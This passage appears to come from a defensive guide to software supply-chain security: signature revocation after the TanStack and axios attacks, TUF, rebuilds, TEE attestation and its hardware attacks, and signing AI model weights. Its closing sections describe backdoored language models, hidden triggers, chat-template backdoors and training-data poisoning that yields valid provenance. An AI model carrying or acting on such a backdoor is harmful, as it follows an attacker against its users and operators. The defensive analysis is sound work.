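The narrowest option is to block specific digests. This works better with short-lived certificates than with a stolen long-lived key. A thief who has the key can keep signing new images, so the blocklist is never complete. With a short-lived certificate, the attacker can't sign more images after the token and certificate expire unless he gets another token. The list for the TanStack attack had 84 entries.

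Alder can also refuse everything from a particular build, which blocks malicious files that nobody has found yet. Refusing TanStack's two compromised release runs would not have blocked any legitimate releases, because both runs failed before their normal publishing step. The gate should take the run number from the certificate rather than the provenance, because the malware at TanStack wrote its own provenance and could have included a different run number.

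Refusing an identity is the broadest option. It is harmless for a throwaway branch like those in the Red Hat attack, but refusing release.yml on main would block every genuine release. Alder could instead refuse only signatures whose trusted time falls within the attack period. If it can't establish that period, it could replace the identity, which is the keyless equivalent of replacing a stolen key. It would move its releases to a workflow with a new filename, check and re-sign the images still in use, and then accept only the new identity.

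### How The Update Framework replaces keys

Alder's customers need a way to check that a revocation notice comes from Alder and that nobody is withholding a newer one. The Update Framework (TUF), which can restrict a key to particular file paths, also supports both checks. It divides the work among four main roles, each of which has its own keys and can require several signatures.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be |
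|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online |

The targets role can delegate signing to other keys, so there may be several targets files. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining targets files that were never current at the same time. The timestamp role needs an online key because an automated process signs with it frequently, but a thief with only that key can't approve a malicious file.

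If Alder used TUF, its gate would start with a trusted copy of the root file and admit an image only if a current targets file listed its digest. To withdraw an image, Alder would leave it out of the next targets file. It could revoke a team's key by leaving out the entry that delegates to that key. With provenance, by contrast, an attestation stays valid until someone forbids the image. TUF would therefore also let Alder block its old March image, which had a serious flaw but genuine provenance.

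Changing the root file takes the agreement of both the old and the new keys. Let *m*(*N*) be the number of signatures that version *N* requires. The gate accepts version *N* + 1 only if it has

at least *m*(*N*) signatures from root keys listed in version *N*, and

at least *m*(*N* + 1) signatures from root keys listed in version *N* + 1

In the specification's example, the first version requires two signatures and the second requires three. A signature can count towards both totals if its key is in both versions, so three people may be enough. A gate that has been offline for a year downloads each intermediate version and checks it against the one before, so it can follow several key changes without anyone reinstalling it.

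Requiring several signatures also prevents a thief from rotating the key. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a key management design, points out that an attacker who steals a key may sign a valid change to his own key before the owner notices. If Alder had only one root key, a thief could use it this way to lock Alder out of its own gates. If Alder gives root keys to five people and requires three signatures, a thief with one key can't do this, and the other four people can remove the stolen key.

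A thief with three of the keys could replace the whole list. Alder would then have to deliver a new root file to every gate by some other route. The TUF specification advises the owner to assume that the attackers have installed malware on the affected machines and calls safe recovery nearly impossible.

Version numbers prevent rollback. Suppose version 31 of Alder's targets file lists the flawed March image, and version 38 leaves it out. An attacker who controls the repository can offer version 31 again with its genuine signatures, but a gate that has seen version 38 refuses it. A newly installed gate has no earlier version to compare it with, so it depends on expiry dates instead.

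Expiry dates also limit how long an attacker can hide a revocation. If Alder's timestamp file expires after a day, a gate whose updates are blocked will detect a problem within a day. TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it, so Alder has to configure the gate to refuse new images once the file expires. An attacker who has also stolen the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamp files for the old snapshot, but only until the snapshot, targets or root file expires.

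Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Regular signing also means that if Alder's timestamp signer were down for more than a day, every gate would stop admitting new images. But the threat is serious for revocation, because a thief who can withhold news of the revocation can keep using the old key.

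### OpenAI's two rotations in 2026

OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Mac apps twice in the spring of 2026. Each time, it issued a new certificate quickly but scheduled the old one to be revoked several weeks later.

The first replacement followed the attack on the axios library. On 31 March, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser.

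OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate, but it treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It blamed the incident on a misconfigured workflow, which identified a component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit and had no waiting period for new packages.

The second replacement followed the TanStack attack, whose malware reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories. These repositories contained signing certificates for several platforms, but OpenAI didn't say whether the signing keys were among the stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* says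 the attack "corrupted the signing keys", which goes further than OpenAI's account.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 31 March | 11 May |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 10 April | 13 May |
| What was exposed | The Mac signing certificate and notarization credentials | Repositories containing signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows |
| Misuse found | None | None |
| Date set for revocation | 8 May | 12 June |
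| Time from attack to that date | 38 days | 32 days |

OpenAI said it delayed revocation both times to give users time to update, because revocation could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine older apps. It promised to revoke sooner if it found any misuse.

Notarization made the delay less risky. When Apple finds no known malware in an app, it issues a ticket, and macOS checks for the ticket as well as the developer's signature. Apple describes signing and notarization as independent processes that different parties can carry out. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app but couldn't have got a ticket for it, so macOS would have blocked it by default. Genuine older apps already had tickets, so they continued to work.

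This second check had two weaknesses. Users can bypass the macOS warning, and the block on new tickets came only after the exposure. The axios malware ran in a workflow that also had the notarization credentials, so before the block a thief might have been able to submit a fake app for notarization. Apple's malware scan would then have been the main obstacle, and it can miss malware. 9to5Mac reports that the security company Jamf found malware in an app with both a valid developer signature and a notarization ticket.

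OpenAI reviewed the notarizations under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody had notarized a fake app, because Apple issues notarization tickets and stores them on its own servers.

While its customers change keys, Alder could use the same approach and have the gates accept the old key only for digests in its release records. Existing images would keep working, and the thief couldn't use the key to get new ones accepted.

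The first revocation still disrupted some users. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS began flagging older versions of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas as malware and moving them to the trash. The apps were genuine, and heise online attributes the warnings to the revoked certificate. Current versions worked normally, but some users had probably not seen OpenAI's notice to update.

The version numbers in OpenAI's two announcements suggest that the second certificate replacement retired the certificate introduced in the first. In April, OpenAI listed ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 as the earliest release with the new certificate. In May, it listed a later version, 1.2026.118, as the last release with the outdated one. The other three apps show the same pattern. OpenAI doesn't say so directly, but the replacement certificate had apparently been in use for only about a month before another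 attack exposed it.

After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing waiting periods for new packages and software that checks their provenance. The two employees' devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download. The waiting period is more likely to have blocked it than the provenance check, because the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance. Onizuka (2026) reminded users in *ChatGPT sur Mac* that the second deadline still stood on 12 June.

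### A new key on a compromised builder

Rotation and revocation don't help if the attacker still controls the builder. If malicious code is still running in Alder's release job, the job will sign malicious images with the new key too. Keyless signing already uses a new key for every signature, but the malware at TanStack obtained a certificate for its own key. Similarly, replacing an npm credential wouldn't have stopped the Red Hat attacker, who published through an employee's stolen GitHub account.

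Alder should therefore stop its release jobs before creating the new key. It has to end the attacker's access to accounts, delete shared caches, review the workflow files and dependencies, and set up the builder again on clean machines. OpenAI took some of these steps after the TanStack attack, when it isolated the affected devices, ended user sessions and temporarily restricted code deployment. Alder's gates can refuse new signatures from the old key during the cleanup, so revocation doesn't have to wait.

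A compromised builder also changes the safe cutoff in the earlier example. If the attacker got into the builder on day −30 and copied the key on day 0, the cutoff becomes day −30. Alder's own release from day −20 may contain malicious code, even though its timestamp still proves that it was signed before the key was stolen.

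## Checking the builder with independent rebuilds and hardware evidence

A compromised builder can produce a malicious image during a genuine release, and the provenance and log entry will look normal. Alder can check the builder by having someone else build the same source and compare the results, or by running the build on a processor that signs a report of the code it loaded.

### Building the same source elsewhere

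Suppose two outside companies act as rebuilders for the pricing service. After each release they fetch the commit *c* from alder/pricing, compile it on their own machines and sign a statement with the digest of the image they got. Alder's gate then has three digests for the same commit, one from GitHub and one from each rebuilder. It can admit an image *a* only if

at least two of *H*(build1(*c*)), *H*(build2(*c*)) and *H*(build3(*c*)) equal *H*(*a*)

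An attacker who poisons a cache on GitHub changes GitHub's image but not the other two, so the gate rejects it. SLSA notes that the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack wouldn't have reached a rebuilder's machines. The rebuilders should commit to their digests before they see GitHub's, because a lazy or dishonest rebuilder could otherwise copy GitHub's digest without building anything.

The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, which means that the same source, tools and instructions always produce identical bytes. Many builds aren't reproducible because compilers insert the current time, archive tools store files in varying order, and linkers record the folder where the build ran. Developers can remove many of these differences, for example by giving the build tools a fixed date. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) adds that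 a rebuilder needs the full set of build tools and about as much computing power as the original build. That is practical for a container image, but not for retraining a large AI model.

If Alder can't make its build reproducible, it can deploy a rebuilder's image instead of GitHub's. This protects Alder from a failure in GitHub's pipeline, but Alder then has to trust that rebuilder without a second result to compare against.

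### The chance that two of three builders are compromised

Suppose an attacker controls each builder with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three are compromised is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 1 in 3,400. With GitHub alone, the chance is 1 in 100. The real risk with three builders is lower still, because the two compromised ones would also have to produce the same malicious image.

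If the gate required all three digests to match, the chance would fall to one in a million. But a single compromised builder could then block every release, and the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is about 3%.

These figures no longer hold if the builders have something in common. Suppose all three use the same compiler, and there is a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with it. All three would then produce the same malicious image, and the gate would see perfect agreement. The total risk becomes

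0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0013

or about 1 in 770, and the compiler accounts for more than three quarters of it. More rebuilders barely help. With five builders, of which three must agree, the risk from separately compromised builders falls to about 1 in 100,000, but the total is still about 1 in 990.

A shared dependency has the same effect. If the pricing service's lock file specifies a malicious version of axios, every builder downloads it and every image contains it. The builders also always share the source code, because comparing their images is only meaningful if they all build the same commit.

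### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Reviewing the compiler's source code doesn't remove this risk. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two hidden additions, one that inserted a back door when it compiled the Unix login program and another that inserted both additions again when it compiled a new copy of itself. The additions therefore persisted even when the compiler's source code was clean.

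The attacker has to add the malicious code to the compiler's source only once. After compiling it, he can restore the clean source. Anyone who then builds the compiler from that source has to use the existing compiler, which adds the malicious code to the new one. Three rebuilders who started from that compiler would get matching login programs, all with a back door.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Let *X* be the suspect compiler, *x* its published source code and *T* a different compiler that can also compile *x*. The tester first confirms that *X* reproduces itself when it compiles *x*, and then makes two more builds:

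*X*1 = *x* compiled with *T*

*X*2 = *x* compiled with *X*1

The bytes of *X*1 will differ from those of *X*, because *T* translates the source into different machine instructions. But both programs come from the same source, so they should produce the same output when they compile *x*. *X*2 should therefore be identical to *X*. If *X* contains Thompson's additions and *T* doesn't, *X*2 won't contain them and will differ from *X*.

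*T* may be slow, produce inefficient programs, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. The test requires deterministic compilation. It also shows only that a compiler matches its source, so an addition still in the source would pass.

Alder can't get the same protection by giving each rebuilder a different compiler, because honest rebuilders would then produce different images. Alder would do better to have someone test one compiler this way and then require every builder to use it.

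### How often outsiders can rebuild a package

Alder can give its rebuilders everything they need for the pricing service, but for the several hundred npm packages inside the image, they usually have only public information. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured how often public information is enough to reproduce a published package. They sampled 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. For the latest release of each, their software tried to find the source commit and build tools, built the package with the registry's standard commands, and compared the result with the published file.

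| Level | What has to match |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every byte |
| 2 | The contents of every file, but not archive details such as timestamps and file order |
| 3 | Everything except a fixed list of differences that don't affect execution, such as generated package metadata |
| 4 | The program's behaviour, even if its code differs |

Solarin and colleagues counted a package as verified if it reached any of the first three levels. They didn't test the fourth because no reliable method exists for arbitrary packages. On npm, the file that holds a package's description also names the scripts that run during installation, so a Level 3 comparison that ignored the whole file could miss malware like that in the Red Hat packages. The researchers ignore only certain fields, and they still don't treat a Level 3 match as proof that every ignored difference is harmless.

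For packages without provenance, the results were as follows. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds verified | Verified share of all sampled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds were verified, but the last column is more useful for planning. A rebuilder could verify only about a quarter of the npm packages in this sample, which excludes packages whose registry page links to no public repository. Better software could probably verify more, though. crates.io did best partly because its packages usually record their source commit.

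Google runs a similar service, OSS Rebuild, which publishes signed results for popular packages. On 600 widely used packages, the researchers' software verified 55% and OSS Rebuild 26%, but the researchers say they may not have used all of OSS Rebuild's features. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it supports (46% against 39%), because people maintain its build instructions for individual packages. Both tools failed to verify the same 39% of the 600 packages.

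Packages with provenance were verified more often in every registry. On npm, 73% of their completed rebuilds were verified, compared with 53% for other packages. Most of this advantage seems to come from the projects themselves, which probably had more orderly release processes to begin with, rather than from the commit recorded in the provenance. Rebuilding the packages that had provenance from the recorded commit, instead of one inferred from other evidence such as version tags, raised the verified share of all these packages by 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on crates.io, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems.

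### Why a mismatch is not proof of an attack

The researchers also examined 134 packages whose rebuilds weren't identical to the published file, and identified 185 causes. Three kinds made up 61% of them:

- The rebuild used a different version of a build tool or dependency (47 cases). One Python package was originally built with version 3.2.3 of a code generator and rebuilt with 3.2.6, which wrote slightly different code.
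- The project's release workflow changed the source before building it, for example by inserting the version number (38 cases).
- The workflow generated extra files that the standard build commands don't produce (28 cases).

All of these can happen in an honest release. The more common problem was that the rebuilder lacked information about the original build. Random variation was a smaller problem, since at least 93% of packages in each registry came out identical when the researchers built them twice on their own server.

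A security team has to open the extra files to tell whether they are malicious, because the TanStack malware was also a file in the published package that a clean rebuild wouldn't contain.

When Solarin and colleagues tried to solve this by rerunning the project's own workflow for 210 packages, the result improved for five, only one of which went from a mismatch to a match. Rerunning the workflow would also weaken the check, because the rebuilder would repeat any malicious step in it, and at Red Hat the attacker wrote the whole workflow.

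Attacks are also rare compared with harmless mismatches. Suppose one npm release in 10,000 contains malware added during the build. At the mismatch rate for packages without provenance, about 4,700 of 10,000 completed rebuilds would fail to match, and one of those would be the attack. Alder couldn't run a gate that rejected all 4,700 releases.

A change in a package's record is more informative. If 20 releases in a row have matched and the next one doesn't, Alder has good reason to hold that release until someone examines the difference. Alder can be stricter with its own pricing service, where it controls every tool version. Mismatches not caused by tampering should be rare there, so the gate can refuse an image by default if its rebuild doesn't match.

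### Building inside a protected virtual machine

Instead of repeating the build, Alder can ask for evidence from the machine that performed it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a computation and signs a report of the code that was loaded. Intel's older SGX isolates part of a program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. The host, meaning the server's own software and the people who control it, isn't supposed to be able to read or change that memory.

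*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that runs on TDX and SEV-SNP. Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which develops the system. A Kettle build of the pricing image would go as follows.

1. An Alder developer fixes every dependency by version and digest in a lock file. Kettle hashes the source, the lock file, the dependencies and the build tools into a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. Its root identifies the complete set of inputs.
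2. The developer sends the host the commit and a nonce, a random number that she uses only once.
3. The host starts a new virtual machine from Kettle's published image. The processor hashes each layer as it loads, from the firmware and the operating system to Kettle itself, and combines the hashes into a launch measurement.
4. Inside the virtual machine, Kettle fetches the source and dependencies and compares them with the expected digests. It stops if anything differs.
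5. Kettle runs Alder's usual build and computes the digest of the finished image.
6. Kettle writes provenance in the SLSA format, including the inputs, the image's digest and the nonce.
7. Kettle requests a report from the processor, which contains the launch measurement and a 64-byte field for Kettle to fill. The processor signs the report with a key that traces back to AMD or Intel.

The launch measurement grows by one step for each layer:

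new measurement = *H*(old measurement, *H*(layer))

A change to any layer, or to the order in which the layers load, gives a different final value. Kettle fills the 64-byte field with

SHA-256(provenance), nonce

The report therefore acts as the signature on the provenance, and Alder has no signing key or identity token for an attacker to steal. The gate verifies the processor's signature and checks that the launch measurement is one it accepts and that the nonce is the one Alder sent. It then checks that the hash of the provenance matches the one in the report, and that the image's digest matches the one in the provenance.

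Verification takes little compute because the gate doesn't repeat the build, but Arko and Asad give no measurements of how much Kettle slows the build itself.

The gate also needs the launch measurement that a genuine copy of Kettle produces. Kettle's developers make its virtual machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and compute the expected value. Hardware evidence therefore still depends on rebuilding, but only once for each version of Kettle instead of once for each release of the pricing service. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a related design for software with secret source code, likewise requires the builder either to be open source and reproducible or to have public program files.

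### What Kettle protects against

Kettle is meant to resist a host with complete control of the server's software. The possible attackers include the cloud company's administrators, other customers on the same machine, and anyone who can alter files in storage or in transit. Kettle addresses dishonest build platforms, a problem that SLSA's Build levels leave open. An intruder who controlled the host could no longer replace a source file during compilation the way the SolarWinds implant did.

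Alder still has to trust the processor's maker, its firmware and the cryptography. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks on the processor and memory. They also acknowledge that some information may leak through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, and that the host can refuse to run a build.

Kettle is weaker against code inside the virtual machine. The pricing service's dependencies run during the build, in the same virtual machine as the software that writes the provenance. According to Arko and Asad, an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues therefore confines the build to an inner sandbox, but Kettle doesn't have one yet. A malicious dependency that took over the virtual machine could change the provenance before step 7. It could probably also request its own report for a false statement.

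Arko and Asad argue that Kettle meets the requirements of Build 3, partly because no code in the virtual machine can reach the processor's signing key. But the malware at TanStack didn't have Fulcio's key either, and only needed to be able to request a certificate. The Build 3 claim seems premature until Kettle separates the build from the software that reports on it. Arko and Asad are also inconsistent about network access, writing that Kettle cuts it off once the inputs have loaded but also listing that protection as still to come.

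### Attacks on the hardware

Attackers who can forge the processor's report don't need to get into Kettle. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device between a server's memory and its processor.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness, which is that the processor encrypts memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer who sees a pattern repeat can work out what it represents without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel dropped this variation when it moved from 512 megabytes of protected memory to as much as a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

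Researchers have since found further attacks, some of which need no physical access.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | A key that signs SGX reports | Physical | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | The protection of SGX memory, including its attestation keys | Brief physical access | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | The key behind SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, keys inside a customer's virtual machine | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 |
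| Fabricked, April 2026 | SEV-SNP memory protection and reports | Control of the host's software | None |
| DDRop, September 2026 | TDX memory protection and reports, with a smaller effect on SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 |
| Mior, September 2026 | SEV-SNP memory protection and reports | Control of the host's software | None |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its researchers work. Chuang and colleagues, who built their equipment from second-hand parts, report that earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

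Among the 2025 attacks, TEE.fail matters most for Kettle because it works against TDX. The researchers extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify the keys that sign reports. The key came from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports.

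De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploit a different weakness, which they call a lack of freshness. The processor can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. Their interposer discards selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were new. On TDX, they used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice.

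### Why the vendors' answer doesn't protect the gate

The manufacturers didn't dispute these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that attacks with an interposer are outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same reason for planning no fix to another physical attack. Both companies also said DDRop was outside the scope of their protections, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

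The position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where few people can open the machine. But those guards don't protect a gate that accepts reports from any genuine processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and sign a report that contains Kettle's correct launch measurement and the hash of his own false provenance. The signature would trace back to Intel, and he wouldn't need to compromise Alder's builder.

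The nonce gives Alder some protection, because the attacker needs one that Alder issued and hasn't used. But the host sees each nonce before the build, and Alder's customers can't tell which nonces are genuine unless Alder tells them.

The gate should therefore also check which processor signed the report. Chuang and colleagues describe users who now require proof that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or who list the individual processors they trust. Kettle's list of accepted values covers the Kettle version, the type of processor and the firmware level, but not individual processors. Alder would have to add this check and update it whenever its cloud provider replaced a server.

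### Attacks that need only software

Fabricked and Mior are a more serious problem for Kettle's claims because they use a malicious host with control of the software, which Kettle is supposed to resist. Both attack AMD's SEV-SNP through the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of the processor and routes their access to memory.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the newer attack. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The malicious host redirects the writes that set up this table to a device it controls. The setup appears to succeed, but the real table is never initialised. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge reports. Fabricked also corrupts memory routing during startup, and Tom's Hardware describes it as working every time.

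AMD treated these attacks as flaws to fix. For Mior, it listed new security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A gate can refuse reports from servers without the fix by requiring a minimum firmware level.

Even this check can fail on Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed from which a Milan processor derives its report-signing keys. They first ran their own code on the security processor, which required only an outdated firmware version. The signing key depends on the seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed should be able to compute the key for a newer version and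 sign a report that appears to come from a patched machine. Alder should refuse all reports from Milan processors.

Researchers have forged attestation reports on both platforms that Kettle supports. Forging a TDX report required physical access to a server, which an attacker can buy, while forging a SEV-SNP report required only control of an unpatched host.

### Choosing between a rebuild and hardware evidence

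A rebuild can expose an altered image, whatever caused the alteration. Hardware evidence identifies the code loaded before the build began, and the gate relies on that code having recorded the result correctly.

| Problem | Independent rebuild | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The build platform alters the image | The digests don't match | The TEE prevents it, unless the host can break its protection |
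| An attacker forges a hardware report | The digests don't match | The gate accepts the report |
| The build isn't reproducible | The comparison gives no clear answer | The evidence still works |
| The lock file names a malicious dependency | Every builder produces the same malicious image | The provenance lists the dependency accurately |
| Someone has tampered with the compiler | The digests differ only if a rebuilder has a clean copy | The provenance records the compiler's digest |

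Independent rebuilds also suit public packages better than hardware evidence does. Anyone can rebuild a public package without its maintainers' help, even long after the release, as long as the source, tools and dependencies are still available. Hardware evidence has to come from the original build, so Alder can't obtain it for an npm package whose maintainers don't use a system like Kettle. Hardware evidence is better for private code, because Alder would have to show its source to independent rebuilders. Kettle can prove its launch measurement first and then receive the source over an encrypted connection that the host can't read.

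For the pricing service, Alder could require both a matching independent rebuild and hardware evidence. An attacker with a forged hardware report would then also need to get two builders to produce the same malicious image. For npm packages, Alder could treat rebuild results as alerts and investigate any package that stops matching its rebuild.

Neither method detects malicious source code, because the rebuilders would compile it too and Kettle's report would correctly identify the commit.

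## Gates for AI model weights

Suppose Alder adds an assistant to the pricing service to answer customers' questions about their quotes. The assistant runs an open-weight language model, meaning the developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Alder downloads them as a directory of large files.

A valid signature on a model's weight files shows that they haven't changed since the key holder signed them. It gives no evidence that the developer used the stated data and code, or that the model has no hidden behaviour. A model with a back door might answer normally until a customer's message contains a particular phrase, then follow the attacker's instructions.

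Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. Testing helps, but only for the inputs someone thinks to try. Container images can also hide malicious code, but a reviewer can read their source or rebuild them.

### Signing a model directory

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format for models of any type and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure. Signing and verification work as follows for Alder's model.

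1. The developer's signing program hashes every file in the directory. Besides the weights, these include the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
2. The program lists each file with its hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. Alder's verifier checks the signature, the signer's identity and the hash of every downloaded file before the server loads the model.

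The manifest protects the smaller files as well as the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites research on back doors in a model's chat template, which formats a user's messages before the model reads them. An attacker can add such a back door without changing the weights.

OMS works with long-lived keys, company certificates and keyless signing through Sigstore. It therefore has the same weaknesses as those methods.

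A gate has to verify a model before it is loaded because some model formats can contain code that runs during loading. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models containing malicious code of this kind on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models. A signature doesn't make these formats safe if the signer is malicious or careless. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that also refuses unsafe formats and quarantines models with missing evidence until a person reviews them. It includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

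### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each one just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. For example, the signature on Llama 3.1 identifies NVIDIA as the publisher but provides no evidence about how Meta trained the model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the format too.

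Checking model signatures is less common than signing models. NVIDIA's serving containers automatically compare the checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The user has to find the right version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verifier by hand.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports the same gap in Kubernetes, where signature enforcement on the download path is still manual. The paper studies KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models. In its usual setup, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads the weights when a new copy of the server starts. Alder's gate has already admitted the container by then, so it never checks the weights.

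| How the model reaches the server | What fetches it | Can a gate verify it at admission? |
|---|---|---|
| As a container image that runs beside the server | Container runtime | Yes |
| As a container image that Kubernetes mounts as a volume | Kubernetes' agent on the machine | Yes, but current tools need extra configuration |
| As a container image that KServe downloads itself (under review) | Storage initializer | No |
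| As files from a model hub or cloud storage | Storage initializer | No |

The answer is "yes" provided the request names the image by its digest, so Alder could package the model as an image and use its existing gate. Packaging the model this way also makes adding servers faster, because each machine keeps a copy. With a 140-gigabyte model, a server on a machine that already had the image was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes for a fresh download from cloud storage. But the first delivery to a machine took about twice as long as a plain download.

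For models that stay in cloud storage, Kliukovkin proposes that the storage initializer check the digest or OMS signature and refuse to start the server if the check fails. A signature check alone would accept an older, flawed version of the model, so the policy should also name the expected model and version. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when he wrote the study. Red Hat ships a separate tool that adds a signature check to selected workloads, but it checks files after they are downloaded and doesn't take KServe's download settings into account.

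Hashing such large files could have been too slow, so Kliukovkin measured it on the 140-gigabyte model.

| Method | Time | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 2,220 seconds | – |
| Hash during the download | 2,220 seconds | Less than 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 3,407 seconds | 53.4% |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time here because the processor can hash faster than the data arrives. The test machine had a slow disk, and the second pass read only about 120 megabytes a second. On much faster storage, hashing might become the bottleneck. Kliukovkin also wrote the proposal that these figures support, but he has published his data and test programs.

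The initializer checks the files once and leaves them on a volume that other containers in the same workload can share. A malicious container could change the files between the check and their use. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) narrow this gap in *Sentry* by hashing the model after it reaches the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. They report speeds up to 269 times those of a conventional processor. Sentry is a research system that assumes an honest signer and secure keys.

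### Valid provenance for a poisoned model

All these checks start from the finished weights. Independent rebuilds can test the earlier steps for ordinary software, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that rebuilds don't work for training because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

One cause is that computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

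(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Training adjusts the weights using sums, and GPUs don't always add the numbers in the same order. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they compound over millions of steps because each step starts from the result of the last. Engineers can force a fixed order in small runs, though this slows them somewhat. The result of a large run also depends on the drivers, the software libraries and how the work is divided among many processors.

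Suppose an attacker breaks into the cluster where a developer trains Alder's model and adds examples that teach it a back door. The cluster's signer then issues provenance that lists the correct code, dataset and machines. An independent party that repeats the training on clean machines gets a different digest, but this would have happened even if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch is not evidence of an attack.

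SLSA and in-toto don't solve this problem, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. They move the trust from the model to whoever attests to its training, so an attacker who compromises the attestor or the training environment can get valid provenance for a poisoned model. This is the same problem as a compromised builder, except that there is no independent rebuild to expose it.

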